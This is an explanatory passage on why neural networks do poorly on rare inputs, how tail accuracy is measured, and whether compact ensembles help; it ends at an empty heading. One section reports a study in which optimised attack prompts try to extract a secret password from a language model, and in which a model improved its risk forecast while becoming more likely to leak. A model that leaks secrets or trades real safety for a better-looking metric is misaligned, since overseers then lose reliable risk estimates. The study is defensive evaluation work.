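# Neural network accuracy on rare inputs, and whether compact ensembles improve it

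## Rare inputs, learned perception and ensembles

A learned perception system is a program trained on examples to identify what is in an image or other sensor reading. Most are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. They are most accurate on the kinds of input that filled their training data and usually less accurate on *rare inputs*, the kinds that make up a small share of that data or of what the system receives in use. In driving, medicine and industrial inspection, unusual cases often have the most at stake. One proposed remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions the system combines. A compact ensemble is meant to do this with about the same computing resources as one network.

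A truck carrying large trees is a rare input that looks little like a vehicle from behind, because branches cover almost the whole body. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving data. A detector, a network that locates the objects around a car, was trained on 50,000 real clips and tested on 99 labelled boxes around tree-hauling trucks. It found one of the 99, a recall (the share of real objects found) of 1.0%. On the regular test set, the same detector scored 66.7% in mean average precision, a standard summary of detection accuracy. Adding 500 synthetic clips of tree-hauling trucks to the training data raised recall on the trucks to 69.7%, while the regular score rose only to 66.8%. With so few real clips, the 99 boxes probably show only a handful of different trucks, so the exact recall figures deserve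 little weight. The contrast between the two scores deserves more, because it shows that a detector can improve greatly on one kind of object with almost no change in its overall score.

Tree-hauling trucks are one of many rare inputs for driving systems. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), which pooled 14 driving datasets, lists police officers, ships and geese among the items that hardly ever occur in them. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) reports that driving systems have become increasingly reliable in frequent traffic scenes but remain brittle when a rare or unusual object appears.

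### How a classifier learns from an average

The simplest perception task is classification, in which a network assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. To the network a small colour photograph is a grid of numbers: 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each make 3,072 of them. The network combines these numbers, layer by layer, according to its weights, and ends with one score for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the probability of class *k* is

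$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_k$ is the score of that class. Xu, in *Deep Learning*, a Georgia Tech lecture, works through a picture of a cat that gets scores of 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "car" and −1.7 for "frog". The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and the probabilities 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The classifier's answer is "car", which is wrong.

Training usually measures a network's error with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. In the cat example, the loss is −ln 0.13, or about 2.04. Had the network assigned "cat" a probability of 0.99, the loss would have been 0.01. Gradient descent then changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply. Engineers ultimately want high accuracy, the share of inputs that the network gets right. But training uses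 the loss instead, because accuracy changes only in jumps, when answers flip between wrong and right, and so has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

The quantity that training lowers is not the loss on any one image. It is the average over the whole training set:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i$$

The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* illustrates this with three images whose losses, under a slightly different formula, are 2.9, 0 and 12.9. The average is 5.27, and most of it comes from the one bad mistake. Among a million images, the same mistake would add only about 0.00001 to the average.

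On one account, this is why networks do badly on rare inputs. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 training images are common and 10 are rare. A change of weights that lowers the loss by 0.02 on every common image and raises it by 1 on every rare one still lowers the average, because 990 × 0.02 is 19.8 and 10 × 1 is only 10. But on each rare image, the probability given to the correct class falls to little more than a third of what it was. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, describe the same effect in practice: common classes appear in more training batches, contribute more of the weight updates, and tend to end up with larger and more stable regions of the space that the classifier divides between classes. A network with enough weights to fit every training image can avoid this trade-off on the training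 set, but it may still fail to recognise new images of a rare kind.

### What people mean by the tail

In a typical collection of photographs, a few classes have many examples and many classes have few. Such data is called *long-tailed* because a bar chart of the classes, ordered from most to least frequent, drops quickly into a long, low tail. Rare classes are the easiest kind of tail to study, since anyone can count the labels. Typical examples are unusual medical findings, seldom-seen species and infrequent factory defects.

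Counting labels does not reveal rare examples within a common class. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), a study from the driving company Waymo, gives the examples of oddly shaped vehicles and pedestrians in Halloween costumes. "Vehicle" and "pedestrian" are common classes, and no label marks these examples as rare, so the researchers had to estimate rarity from how few other objects were nearby in the detector's internal representation. The tree-hauling truck is another example, as are unusual combinations of ordinary things. An object, a position and a movement may each be familiar even though the three almost never occur together.

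An *out-of-distribution input* comes from a source or condition that the training data did not represent at all. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a driving "corner case" as such an input, one whose probability under the training data is close to zero. It distinguishes a new object in an otherwise familiar scene from a change that alters the whole image but leaves its contents familiar. For a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images with no bad weather and no airplanes, an airplane on the road would be a new object, and fog would be a change to the whole image. A softmax classifier handles the airplane poorly because its probabilities must add up to one over its classes, which usually don't include "none of these".

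On this definition, an input is out-of-distribution only relative to some training set. Fog stops being a corner case once the training data includes foggy images. Schmidt and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without this definition. An earlier catalogue of driving anomalies, built from examples, included the traffic jam, although the automated driving systems that BMW and Daimler sell operate only in traffic jams.

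Some networks estimate a continuous quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle or the rainfall in the next hour, instead of choosing a class. Their tail consists of extreme values, for which the network has to produce a number at the edge of the range in its training data, or beyond it. Good accuracy on rare classes is weak evidence of good accuracy on these extreme values.

*Subsampled Ensemble Can Improve Generalization Tail Exponentially* (Qian, Ying and colleagues, 2025) uses "tail" to refer to the chance that a round of training yields an unusually poor model. It shows that a certain way of building ensembles can make that chance shrink much faster. This is not evidence about rare inputs, though the title could easily suggest it is.

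### Rare is not the same as hard

A network's errors do not reliably show what its training data lacked. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, trained five copies of a standard image network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Recall was 95% for "motorcycle" and 51% for "boy". Every class had the same number of training images, so frequency cannot explain the gap. Single images can also be hard for reasons other than class frequency. One frog image in the related CIFAR-10 collection got a probability of 0.4974 for "frog" and 0.4875 for "deer", although both classes had thousands of training examples.

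Networks can also recognise some rare classes more accurately than common ones. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) cites two studies, from 2022 and 2023, that found this. A network may need few examples to learn an object with a distinctive shape.

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, measured the overlap between rare and hard episodes in short clips from videos of people walking through cities. They scored each episode for the rarity of its combination of objects and movement, and separately for the error of a navigation model that had to plan the walker's path. Of the hard episodes, those with the largest errors, 24.18% were also rare. That is several times the share of rare episodes in the whole set, so rare episodes were more likely to be hard. But about three-quarters of the hard episodes were of common kinds.

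Jiang and colleagues call an input rare when the model has too few examples of it, which more data can fix. They call it hard when the input itself is ambiguous, as with a car almost wholly hidden behind another, and more data will not help. This distinction is useful but too simple. Pukowski and Osmani added synthetic images of the hard classes to their balanced data and narrowed the recall gap between easy and hard classes on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.138, so more data did help with some of the difficulty. Part of the explanation may be that a class with many examples overall can still contain small clusters with few examples, in which case some of what looks hard at the class level is rare within the class.

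Better results on difficult inputs do not show that a remedy improves results on rare ones, so a study has to define rarity without reference to the model's errors.

### How an average hides the tail

The arithmetic is short. Let 1% of inputs be rare, and let a classifier get 99% of the common inputs right and 50% of the rare ones. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.50 = 0.985$$

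or 98.5%. Now make the classifier perfect on every rare input and change nothing else. Overall accuracy rises to 99.0%. A complete cure is worth half a point, and a developer who watched only the overall figure could have got almost the same half point by moving common inputs from 99% to 99.5% and leaving the rare ones at a coin toss.

In 10,000 inputs, the 9,900 common ones produce 99 errors and the 100 rare ones produce 50. The rare 1% of inputs therefore accounts for about a third of all mistakes, even if a mistake about a tree-hauling truck is counted as no more serious than one about a parked car.

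Xia and colleagues write the general rule as a sum over kinds of input *z*:

$$R(f) = \sum_z p(z)\, r_f(z)$$

Here $R(f)$ is the average error of model *f*, $p(z)$ is how often inputs of kind *z* occur, and $r_f(z)$ is the model's error on them. When $p(z)$ is tiny, even a large $r_f(z)$ barely changes the sum. Tests can address this by reporting *tail accuracy*, the accuracy on rare inputs alone, although it is hard to define which inputs count as rare and to collect enough of them.

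### Ensembles, members and compact ensembles

An *ensemble* is a set of trained networks whose predictions a system combines, and each network is a *member*. The five detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained are typical members. They had the same design and training settings, and differed only in their random starting weights. Networks that start from different weights end up with different weights and make slightly different mistakes.

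For classifiers the usual way to combine members is to average their probabilities, class by class. Suppose that three members look at the back of a tree-hauling truck:

| | Truck | Tree | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Member B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Member C | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Member A alone would answer "tree", but the ensemble answers "truck" because A was only slightly wrong and the other two members outweighed it. Unlike majority voting, averaging can let one confidently wrong member outweigh two that are right. If A had given "tree" 0.98 and the other classes 0.01 each, the averages would have been 0.44 for "tree" and 0.40 for "truck". Averaging also would not have helped if all three members had learned to mistake foliage for a tree. For continuous quantities, an average can never exceed the highest member's prediction,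 so if every member underestimates an extreme value, the ensemble does too.

Ensembles often help. *Reliable uncertainty with cheaper neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that studies in fields from healthcare to tourism found that an ensemble can outperform any of its members. But three full-size networks take about three times the computation and memory of one, and a single network given three times the resources might have improved too. A *compact ensemble* avoids this objection by using about the same total resources as one standard network. Its members either are small or share most of their weights.

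Some people attribute failures on rare inputs to a lack of examples and expect more data and larger models to fix them. Others blame the training objective, which rewards average performance. Advocates of ensembles, including compact ones, expect the combined networks to do better where a single network is weak. Safety engineers prefer to assume that any network will sometimes fail, so they add independent backups and a safe fallback. The disagreement depends largely on three factual questions: whether an ensemble is more accurate than a single network that uses the same compute, whether its gains are on rare inputs, and whether separately trained networks fail on the same inputs.

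## How accuracy on rare inputs is measured

Whether an ensemble is more accurate on rare inputs depends partly on how researchers measure accuracy. The usual measures define rare inputs differently and give them different weights, so a method that raises one score can lower another.

### Accuracy by class frequency

Studies of classifiers usually group the classes by number of training images and report accuracy for each group. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) set the thresholds that later studies adopted: *many-shot* classes have more than 100 training images, *medium-shot* classes 20 to 100, and *few-shot* classes fewer than 20. It applied them to ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed subset of the photograph collection ImageNet. According to *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020), the ImageNet-LT training set has 115,846 images in 1,000 classes,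 of which 391 are many-shot, 473 medium-shot and 136 few-shot. The test set has 50 images of each class.

*Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhang, Hooi and colleagues, 2021) reports that an ordinary network trained on ImageNet-LT correctly classified 68.1% of many-shot test images, 41.5% of medium-shot ones and 14.0% of few-shot ones. With balanced softmax, a loss that compensates for class frequency, few-shot accuracy rose to 33.4% and many-shot accuracy fell to 64.1%. The two figures should be read together because a network can raise its few-shot accuracy simply by predicting rare labels more often. Few-shot accuracy covers only images that truly belong to rare classes, so a common image wrongly given a rare label lowers many-shot accuracy instead. Neither figure separately measures accuracy on rare examples within a common class,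 such as a pedestrian in a Halloween costume, which are counted with the rest of that class.

### Balanced and deployment-weighted test sets

Overall accuracy counts each class in proportion to its share of the test set. In a balanced test set all the shares are equal. In a deployment-weighted one, each class has the share that it has in use. Zhang and colleagues tested both of their networks on several mixes of the ImageNet-LT classes:

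| Test set | Standard training | Balanced softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed 50 to 1, like the training data | 66.1% | 63.2% |
| Balanced | 48.0% | 52.3% |
| Skewed 50 to 1, in reverse | 27.6% | 40.8% |

Standard training wins on the first test set but loses on the other two. The standard network's few-shot accuracy stayed between 13.8% and 14.0% on every mix of classes, so its overall score changed almost entirely because the mix changed.

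A deployment-weighted score better predicts how many mistakes a system will make, provided that the mix of inputs stays the same. The mix may change, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of a car trained in a city, where pedestrians are common and stones on the road are rare, and then driven in the mountains. A balanced score is more informative about rare classes. On a skewed test set, a useless network can get a passable score. *Distilling Long-tailed Datasets* (2024) describes a network that gave every image the label of the most common of ten classes and scored 44.7%, because that was the class's share of the test images. It would have scored 10% on a balanced test set.

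### Average precision on rare categories

An object detector draws boxes and gives each one a category and a confidence score. To compute average precision for one category, the evaluator ranks that category's boxes from most to least confident and goes down the list, tracking recall and *precision*, the share of boxes so far that are correct. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. *LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) introduced a detection dataset with more than 1,000 categories and reported average precision separately for rare categories (1 to 10 training images), common ones (11 to 100) and frequent ones (over 100).

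On the LVIS benchmark, the score for rare categories depended heavily on the limit on boxes per image. The benchmark kept only the 300 most confident boxes in each image, across all categories, so boxes for frequent categories crowded out correct boxes for rare ones. When Dave, Dollár and colleagues (2021) raised the limit to 10,000 in *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, the same detector's average precision on rare categories rose from 12.6 to 19.8. With the limit left at 300, they still gained 2.9 points on rare categories by keeping only the top 10,000 boxes per category over the whole test set, which made room for less confident boxes of rare categories. Many published improvements did not carry over to an evaluation without the per-image limit, so a rare-category gain from that period may reflect only a change in how a method ranked its boxes.

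Even without the limit, average precision doesn't measure whether confidence levels are comparable across categories. It ranks each category's boxes separately, so a detector can assign far too much confidence to stones and far too little to pedestrians without lowering its result, although this would cause errors in a car that applies one confidence threshold to every category. Dave and colleagues proposed a second metric that ranks the boxes of all categories together.

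Studies of *open-vocabulary* detection, in which a detector has to find categories that were not in its training data, also report rare-category scores, but from a different test. *NoOVD* (2026), for example, withholds all 337 rare LVIS categories from training, so its rare-category score measures accuracy on new categories, not on categories with few examples.

### Worst-group accuracy and the choice of groups

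Worst-group accuracy is a network's lowest accuracy on any of a set of predefined groups. A standard test for it is Waterbirds, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images made by pasting a bird from one photograph onto the background of another. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, whereas the test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. The background is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in training but not in general. Bird type and background together define four groups, two of which are rare in training: waterbirds over land and landbirds over water.

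The same network can get very different scores on these groups, depending on the measure. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that an ordinary network scored 98.1% with the groups weighted as in training, 88.1% with equal weights and 70.7% on the worst group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the three scores were 95.3%, 81.2% and 44.9%.

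Worst-group accuracy depends on how the images are grouped. Suppose a network correctly classifies 97% of waterbirds over water, 71% of waterbirds over land, and more than 84% of every group of landbirds. Its worst-group accuracy is 71%. If the two waterbird groups are the same size, an analyst who grouped the same images only by type of bird would report 84%, the average of the two waterbird figures, and would miss the lower accuracy on waterbirds over land.

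The important groups often have no label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the labels did not identify. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that such failures do not always correspond to the patient and scanner information that developers have. High worst-group accuracy is therefore evidence only about the groups that were measured.

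### Corruption error and effective robustness

Other measures concern out-of-distribution inputs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five severities. *Mean corruption error* compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) writes it as

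$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \text{err}_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \text{err}^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}$$

where *c* is the corruption and *s* the severity. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. The division adjusts for difficulty. AlexNet gets 88.6% of images wrong under Gaussian noise but only 56.5% under altered brightness, so a network with a 40% error rate on both scores 45 on noise and 71 on brightness.

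ImageNet-C has become a weaker test as training sets have grown. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that huge collections of web images already contain blur and compression, so a network trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C because it has seen the corruptions before. Their replacement uses six distortions too strange to be common on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Models that had plateaued on ImageNet-C differed widely on the new test. However, the new test is less realistic, since a car's camera would not produce a mosaic.

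*Effective robustness* addresses a different problem: networks with higher ordinary accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) plots one against the other for many standard networks and fits a straight line. Before fitting, it puts both accuracies on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy *p* with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The effective robustness of a network *f* is its distance above the line, converted back to points of accuracy:

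$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f))$$

where $\beta$ is the out-of-distribution accuracy that the line predicts from ordinary accuracy. Suppose that the line predicts 69% for a network with 80% ordinary accuracy and 83% for one with 90%. If the first network actually gets 72%, its effective robustness is 3 points. If the second gets 83%, its effective robustness is zero, yet it is still the more accurate network on the unusual inputs. Effective robustness is useful for finding out whether a method does something beyond raising accuracy in general, and a poor guide to which network to install.

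Measuring effective robustness also depends on fitting the right line between ordinary accuracy and accuracy out of distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines for networks trained on ImageNet and on a set of web photographs, and shows that the choice of ordinary test set affects the comparison between them. Some shifts produce no line, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) acknowledges. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can reverse the slope, so that networks with higher ordinary accuracy do worse out of distribution.

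### Average loss over the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk*, a measure borrowed from finance, doesn't require dividing the inputs into groups. It is the average loss over a chosen fraction α of the inputs, such as 10%, that have the highest loss.

For plain accuracy this adds nothing. When each answer is simply right (loss 0) or wrong (loss 1), Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that

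$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{error rate}}{\alpha}\right)$$

Any classifier that gets 4% of inputs wrong has a value of 0.4 at α = 10%, no matter which inputs they are. The measure is more informative with a graded loss such as cross-entropy.

Zhai and colleagues also show how using several models can change the result. If five classifiers are each 90% accurate, and at least four of them are right on every input, each one alone has a value of 1 at α = 10%. A system that picks one of the five at random for every input is still 90% accurate on average, but no input has more than a one-in-five chance of a wrong answer, so the value falls to 0.2. A majority vote among the five would be right every time, though the errors of real networks seldom overlap so little. In either case, the "worst" inputs are the ones the model gets wrong, which need not be rare.

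### What fifty images can show

Tests on rare inputs are usually small. If a network gets 30 of 50 rare images right, its measured accuracy is 60%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.069$$

If a network scores 60% on about 50 images, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, each way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. Halving the interval requires four times as many images, and narrowing it to 2 points either way requires about 2,300. These figures assume the images are independent. Fifty frames of the same truck provide much less information than photographs of fifty different trucks. When two networks are tested on the same images, a paired test can often detect a smaller difference by comparing their results image by image.

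Noise also biases worst-group accuracy downwards, because this metric is the lowest of several measured accuracies. If ten groups all have a true accuracy of 80% and 50 test images each, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 71% on average.

The opposite bias appears when researchers use a tiny validation set to choose between models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a case with only two validation images from the rare group. A model that guesses between two classes has a one-in-four chance of getting both right. If ten such models guess independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets both right and appears perfectly accurate on the rare group.

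Accuracy also varies between training runs, and the interval above does not include this variation. Gupta and colleagues trained the same detector repeatedly on LVIS. The standard deviation of average precision between runs was 0.80 points on rare categories and 0.07 on frequent ones. A one-point gain on rare categories from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a method works.

### No failures in n trials

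The standard-error formula breaks down when a test produces no failures, since it then gives an interval of zero width. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, where *p* is the true failure rate. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A detector that finds all of 100 rare objects could still miss 3% of them.

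*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The required mileage is 3 divided by the death rate. *Driving to Safety*, the original 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock, put the mileage needed to show reliability at hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles, which would have taken the fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years.

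Fleets have since grown, and Waymo's figures for its five service areas add up to about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. The 3/n rule would apply to these miles only if they included no fatal crash. Less extreme events provide evidence sooner. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. However, the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

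Even 271 million miles show little about any one rare input. If a particular kind of obstacle appears once in 10 million miles, the fleet would meet it about 27 times over that distance. If it handled all 27 correctly, its true failure rate on that obstacle could still be roughly 11%.

### Failure rates too low to sample

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate failure rates without waiting for failures to occur naturally. Most recent work studies language models, but the statistical methods apply equally to perception models.

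With *importance sampling*, testers deliberately draw more of the inputs that are likely to cause failures, then correct for this by giving each failure a weight equal to the input's natural probability divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a person lying in the road appears in one scene in 100,000, and testers put such a person in 500 of 1,000 simulated scenes. Each of these scenes has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. If the detector misses the person in 50 of them and makes no other mistakes, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million. Random sampling would need about a million scenes to produce one such failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) cites 10- to 20-fold reductions in the number of samples needed for harmful language-model outputs with probabilities near one in 10,000.

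Calculating the weights requires a realistic estimate of how often each input occurs. Without one, testers may have a collection of failures but no failure rate, a distinction that *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses. Testers also have to know roughly which kinds of input are likely to cause failures. If the detector also fails on overturned trucks and the testers didn't include any, the estimated failure rate will be too low.

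Analysing the network's internals might remove the need to find a failing input. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a failure that happens only when 20 internal features are active together. If each is active one time in 100, and they are independent, the failure probability is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is far too small to measure by sampling. This estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. In a perception network, features that respond to rain, glare and darkness would tend to be active at the same time, so the true probability could be far higher.

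So far the results are modest. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests on small language models with one to four layers, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by a method based on the last layer's internal values, and plain sampling was the least accurate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that beats random sampling without running the network on any inputs, but only for wide, untrained networks with random weights.

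### Forecasting failures from near misses

A third approach extrapolates from near misses. Each test input gets a risk score for how close it came to causing a failure, so a test without any failures is still informative. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern: the logarithm of the share of inputs above a score τ is close to a straight line,

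$$\log S(\tau) \approx a\tau + b$$

Suppose that among 1,000 test inputs, 100 score above 2, 10 above 3 and one above 4. Each extra point cuts the share tenfold, so if this trend continues, one input in a million will score above 7. If the system fails at scores above 7, its estimated failure rate is therefore one in a million.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse when such forecasts go wrong. The line may bend beyond the observed scores, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The more dangerous error occurs when the test set lacks a whole kind of input. If a driving test contains no tree-hauling trucks, its highest scores come from the most awkward ordinary vehicles, and extending the line predicts only the scores of even more awkward ordinary vehicles. Once deployment is large enough to include the trucks, their scores can lie far above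 the line. Fitting a better curve would not help, because the scores on ordinary vehicles may contain almost no information about the trucks.

Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation in a game in which a language model has to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually had at least one. The problem also occurred with prompts from real users. On prompts marked as toxic, the forecast risk that a reply would begin with an offensive word was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

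Their remedy changes the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, and fine-tuned the model to reduce the error of the forecast from one to the other. A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5, so they blocked training signals that would raise a risk score. With this restriction, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in a navigation task with rare traps, and the worst-case risk also fell. In the navigation task, ordinary training for better performance reduced the error just as much, by a factor of 15, but the new method did better once a statistical correction was added to both forecasts.

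The experiments did not include perception systems, and the new test sets contained only kinds of input that appeared in the training data. A developer could use the method to make failures on tree-hauling trucks easier to predict, but would first need enough training examples of them.

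## The view that rare inputs fail for lack of examples and scale

The simplest explanation for why a detector misses trucks hauling trees is that its training data contained very few of them. On this view, rare inputs are an ordinary learning problem with too little data, and the remedy is to collect more examples and train models large enough to learn from them. Cheng and colleagues' result fits this view well, since their detector found most of those trucks once its training data included synthetic clips of them.

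### Why one example can matter

Image classifiers typically fit 95 to 100% of their training images, including unusual and mislabelled ones, even when they get only 50 to 80% of new images right. Standard theory treats this memorisation as a fault. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a learner must memorise to come close to the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data.

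He treats each class as a mixture of subgroups. The class "bird", for example, covers many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, so even a large training set contains exactly one example of many subgroups. A learner can do little better than guess about a subgroup it has never seen, but fitting a single image from that subgroup will probably improve its answers on other members.

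How much memorising an image helps depends on how common its subgroup is. In a training set of 50,000 images, a subgroup that makes up one input in 50,000 will appear about once. It will appear about 20 times in the next million inputs, and a learner that memorised the one training image may get all 20 right. Another image may come from a subgroup so rare that it got into the training set by luck and will not appear again, so memorising it gains nothing. With only one example of each, the learner cannot tell which image is useful and has to memorise both. It has to memorise some wrong labels for the same reason, because when nothing else in the data resembles an image, its label is the best evidence available. It does not need to memorise a wrong label on a common kind of image, because the labels of many similar images contradict it.

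Feldman measures memorisation by comparing networks trained with and without an example. For example *i*, with image $x_i$ and label $y_i$, in a training set *S*,

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h_S(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[h_{S \setminus i}(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $h_S$ is a network trained on the whole set and $h_{S \setminus i}$ is one trained without the example. A value near 1 means that networks get the image right only if it was in their training data.

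His main theorem puts a price on failing to memorise. In the basic version, in which every label is correct,

$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 m$$

Here *m* is the expected number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that appeared exactly once. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common subgroup is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the training examples then come from a subgroup that appears only once, and $\tau_1$ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten classes, a learner that guesses on those examples instead of memorising them gets nine-tenths of them wrong. This adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to its error.

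Even the best possible learner would be wrong about 15% of the time in this case, because roughly 17% of new inputs belong to subgroups with no training example. Memorising avoids the 7 points of error, but within Feldman's model only more data can reduce the remaining 15%.

### Testing the theory on real networks

Nobody has a list of the subgroups in a real collection of photographs, so the theory has to be tested indirectly. If it is true, there should be many test images that networks get right mainly because of one memorised training image. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for such pairs. Removing each training image in turn and retraining would have taken millions of runs, so they instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100. About 1,400 of the ImageNet networks were trained with any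 given image and 600 without it, so the difference between the two groups' accuracy on each test image estimates the training image's effect.

Feldman and Zhang counted a pair if the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. Of these test images, 1,298 were paired with only one training image. On CIFAR-100, the pairs involved 8.88% of the test set. When Feldman and Zhang retrained CIFAR-100 networks without the training images in those pairs, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, and overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%.

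The affected images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so the removed training images had helped with closely related images and almost nothing else, as the theory predicts. The large drop on the affected images is itself unsurprising, since the researchers had picked them for their sensitivity. Some of the effect is also an artefact, because the strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of these showed similar-looking things in unrelated photographs.

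Later work broadly supports the theory. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that Zheng and Jiang found evidence for it in text data, but warns that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help models handle new combinations of their features.

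Under this theory, anything that limits memorising should hurt rare subgroups most. Feldman and Zhang expect this to include compressing a network to save memory, so the small members of a compact ensemble may start at a disadvantage on rare inputs.

### Better models are usually better on unusual inputs

Gains on ordinary inputs usually carry over to unusual ones, so scale can help more widely. The line that Taori and colleagues fitted in 2020 to measure effective robustness shows this pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* reports strong correlations between the two kinds of accuracy on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose. The correlations held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. A developer who improves a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs can therefore expect it to do better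 under many changed conditions as well.

The correlation was weaker for some kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images. Sanyal and colleagues' reversed slopes are another exception. The correlation is also only indirect evidence about rare inputs, because most of these test sets show familiar classes under new conditions. Even a network on the line is usually less accurate on the unusual inputs than on the ordinary ones.

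### What ten times the data buys

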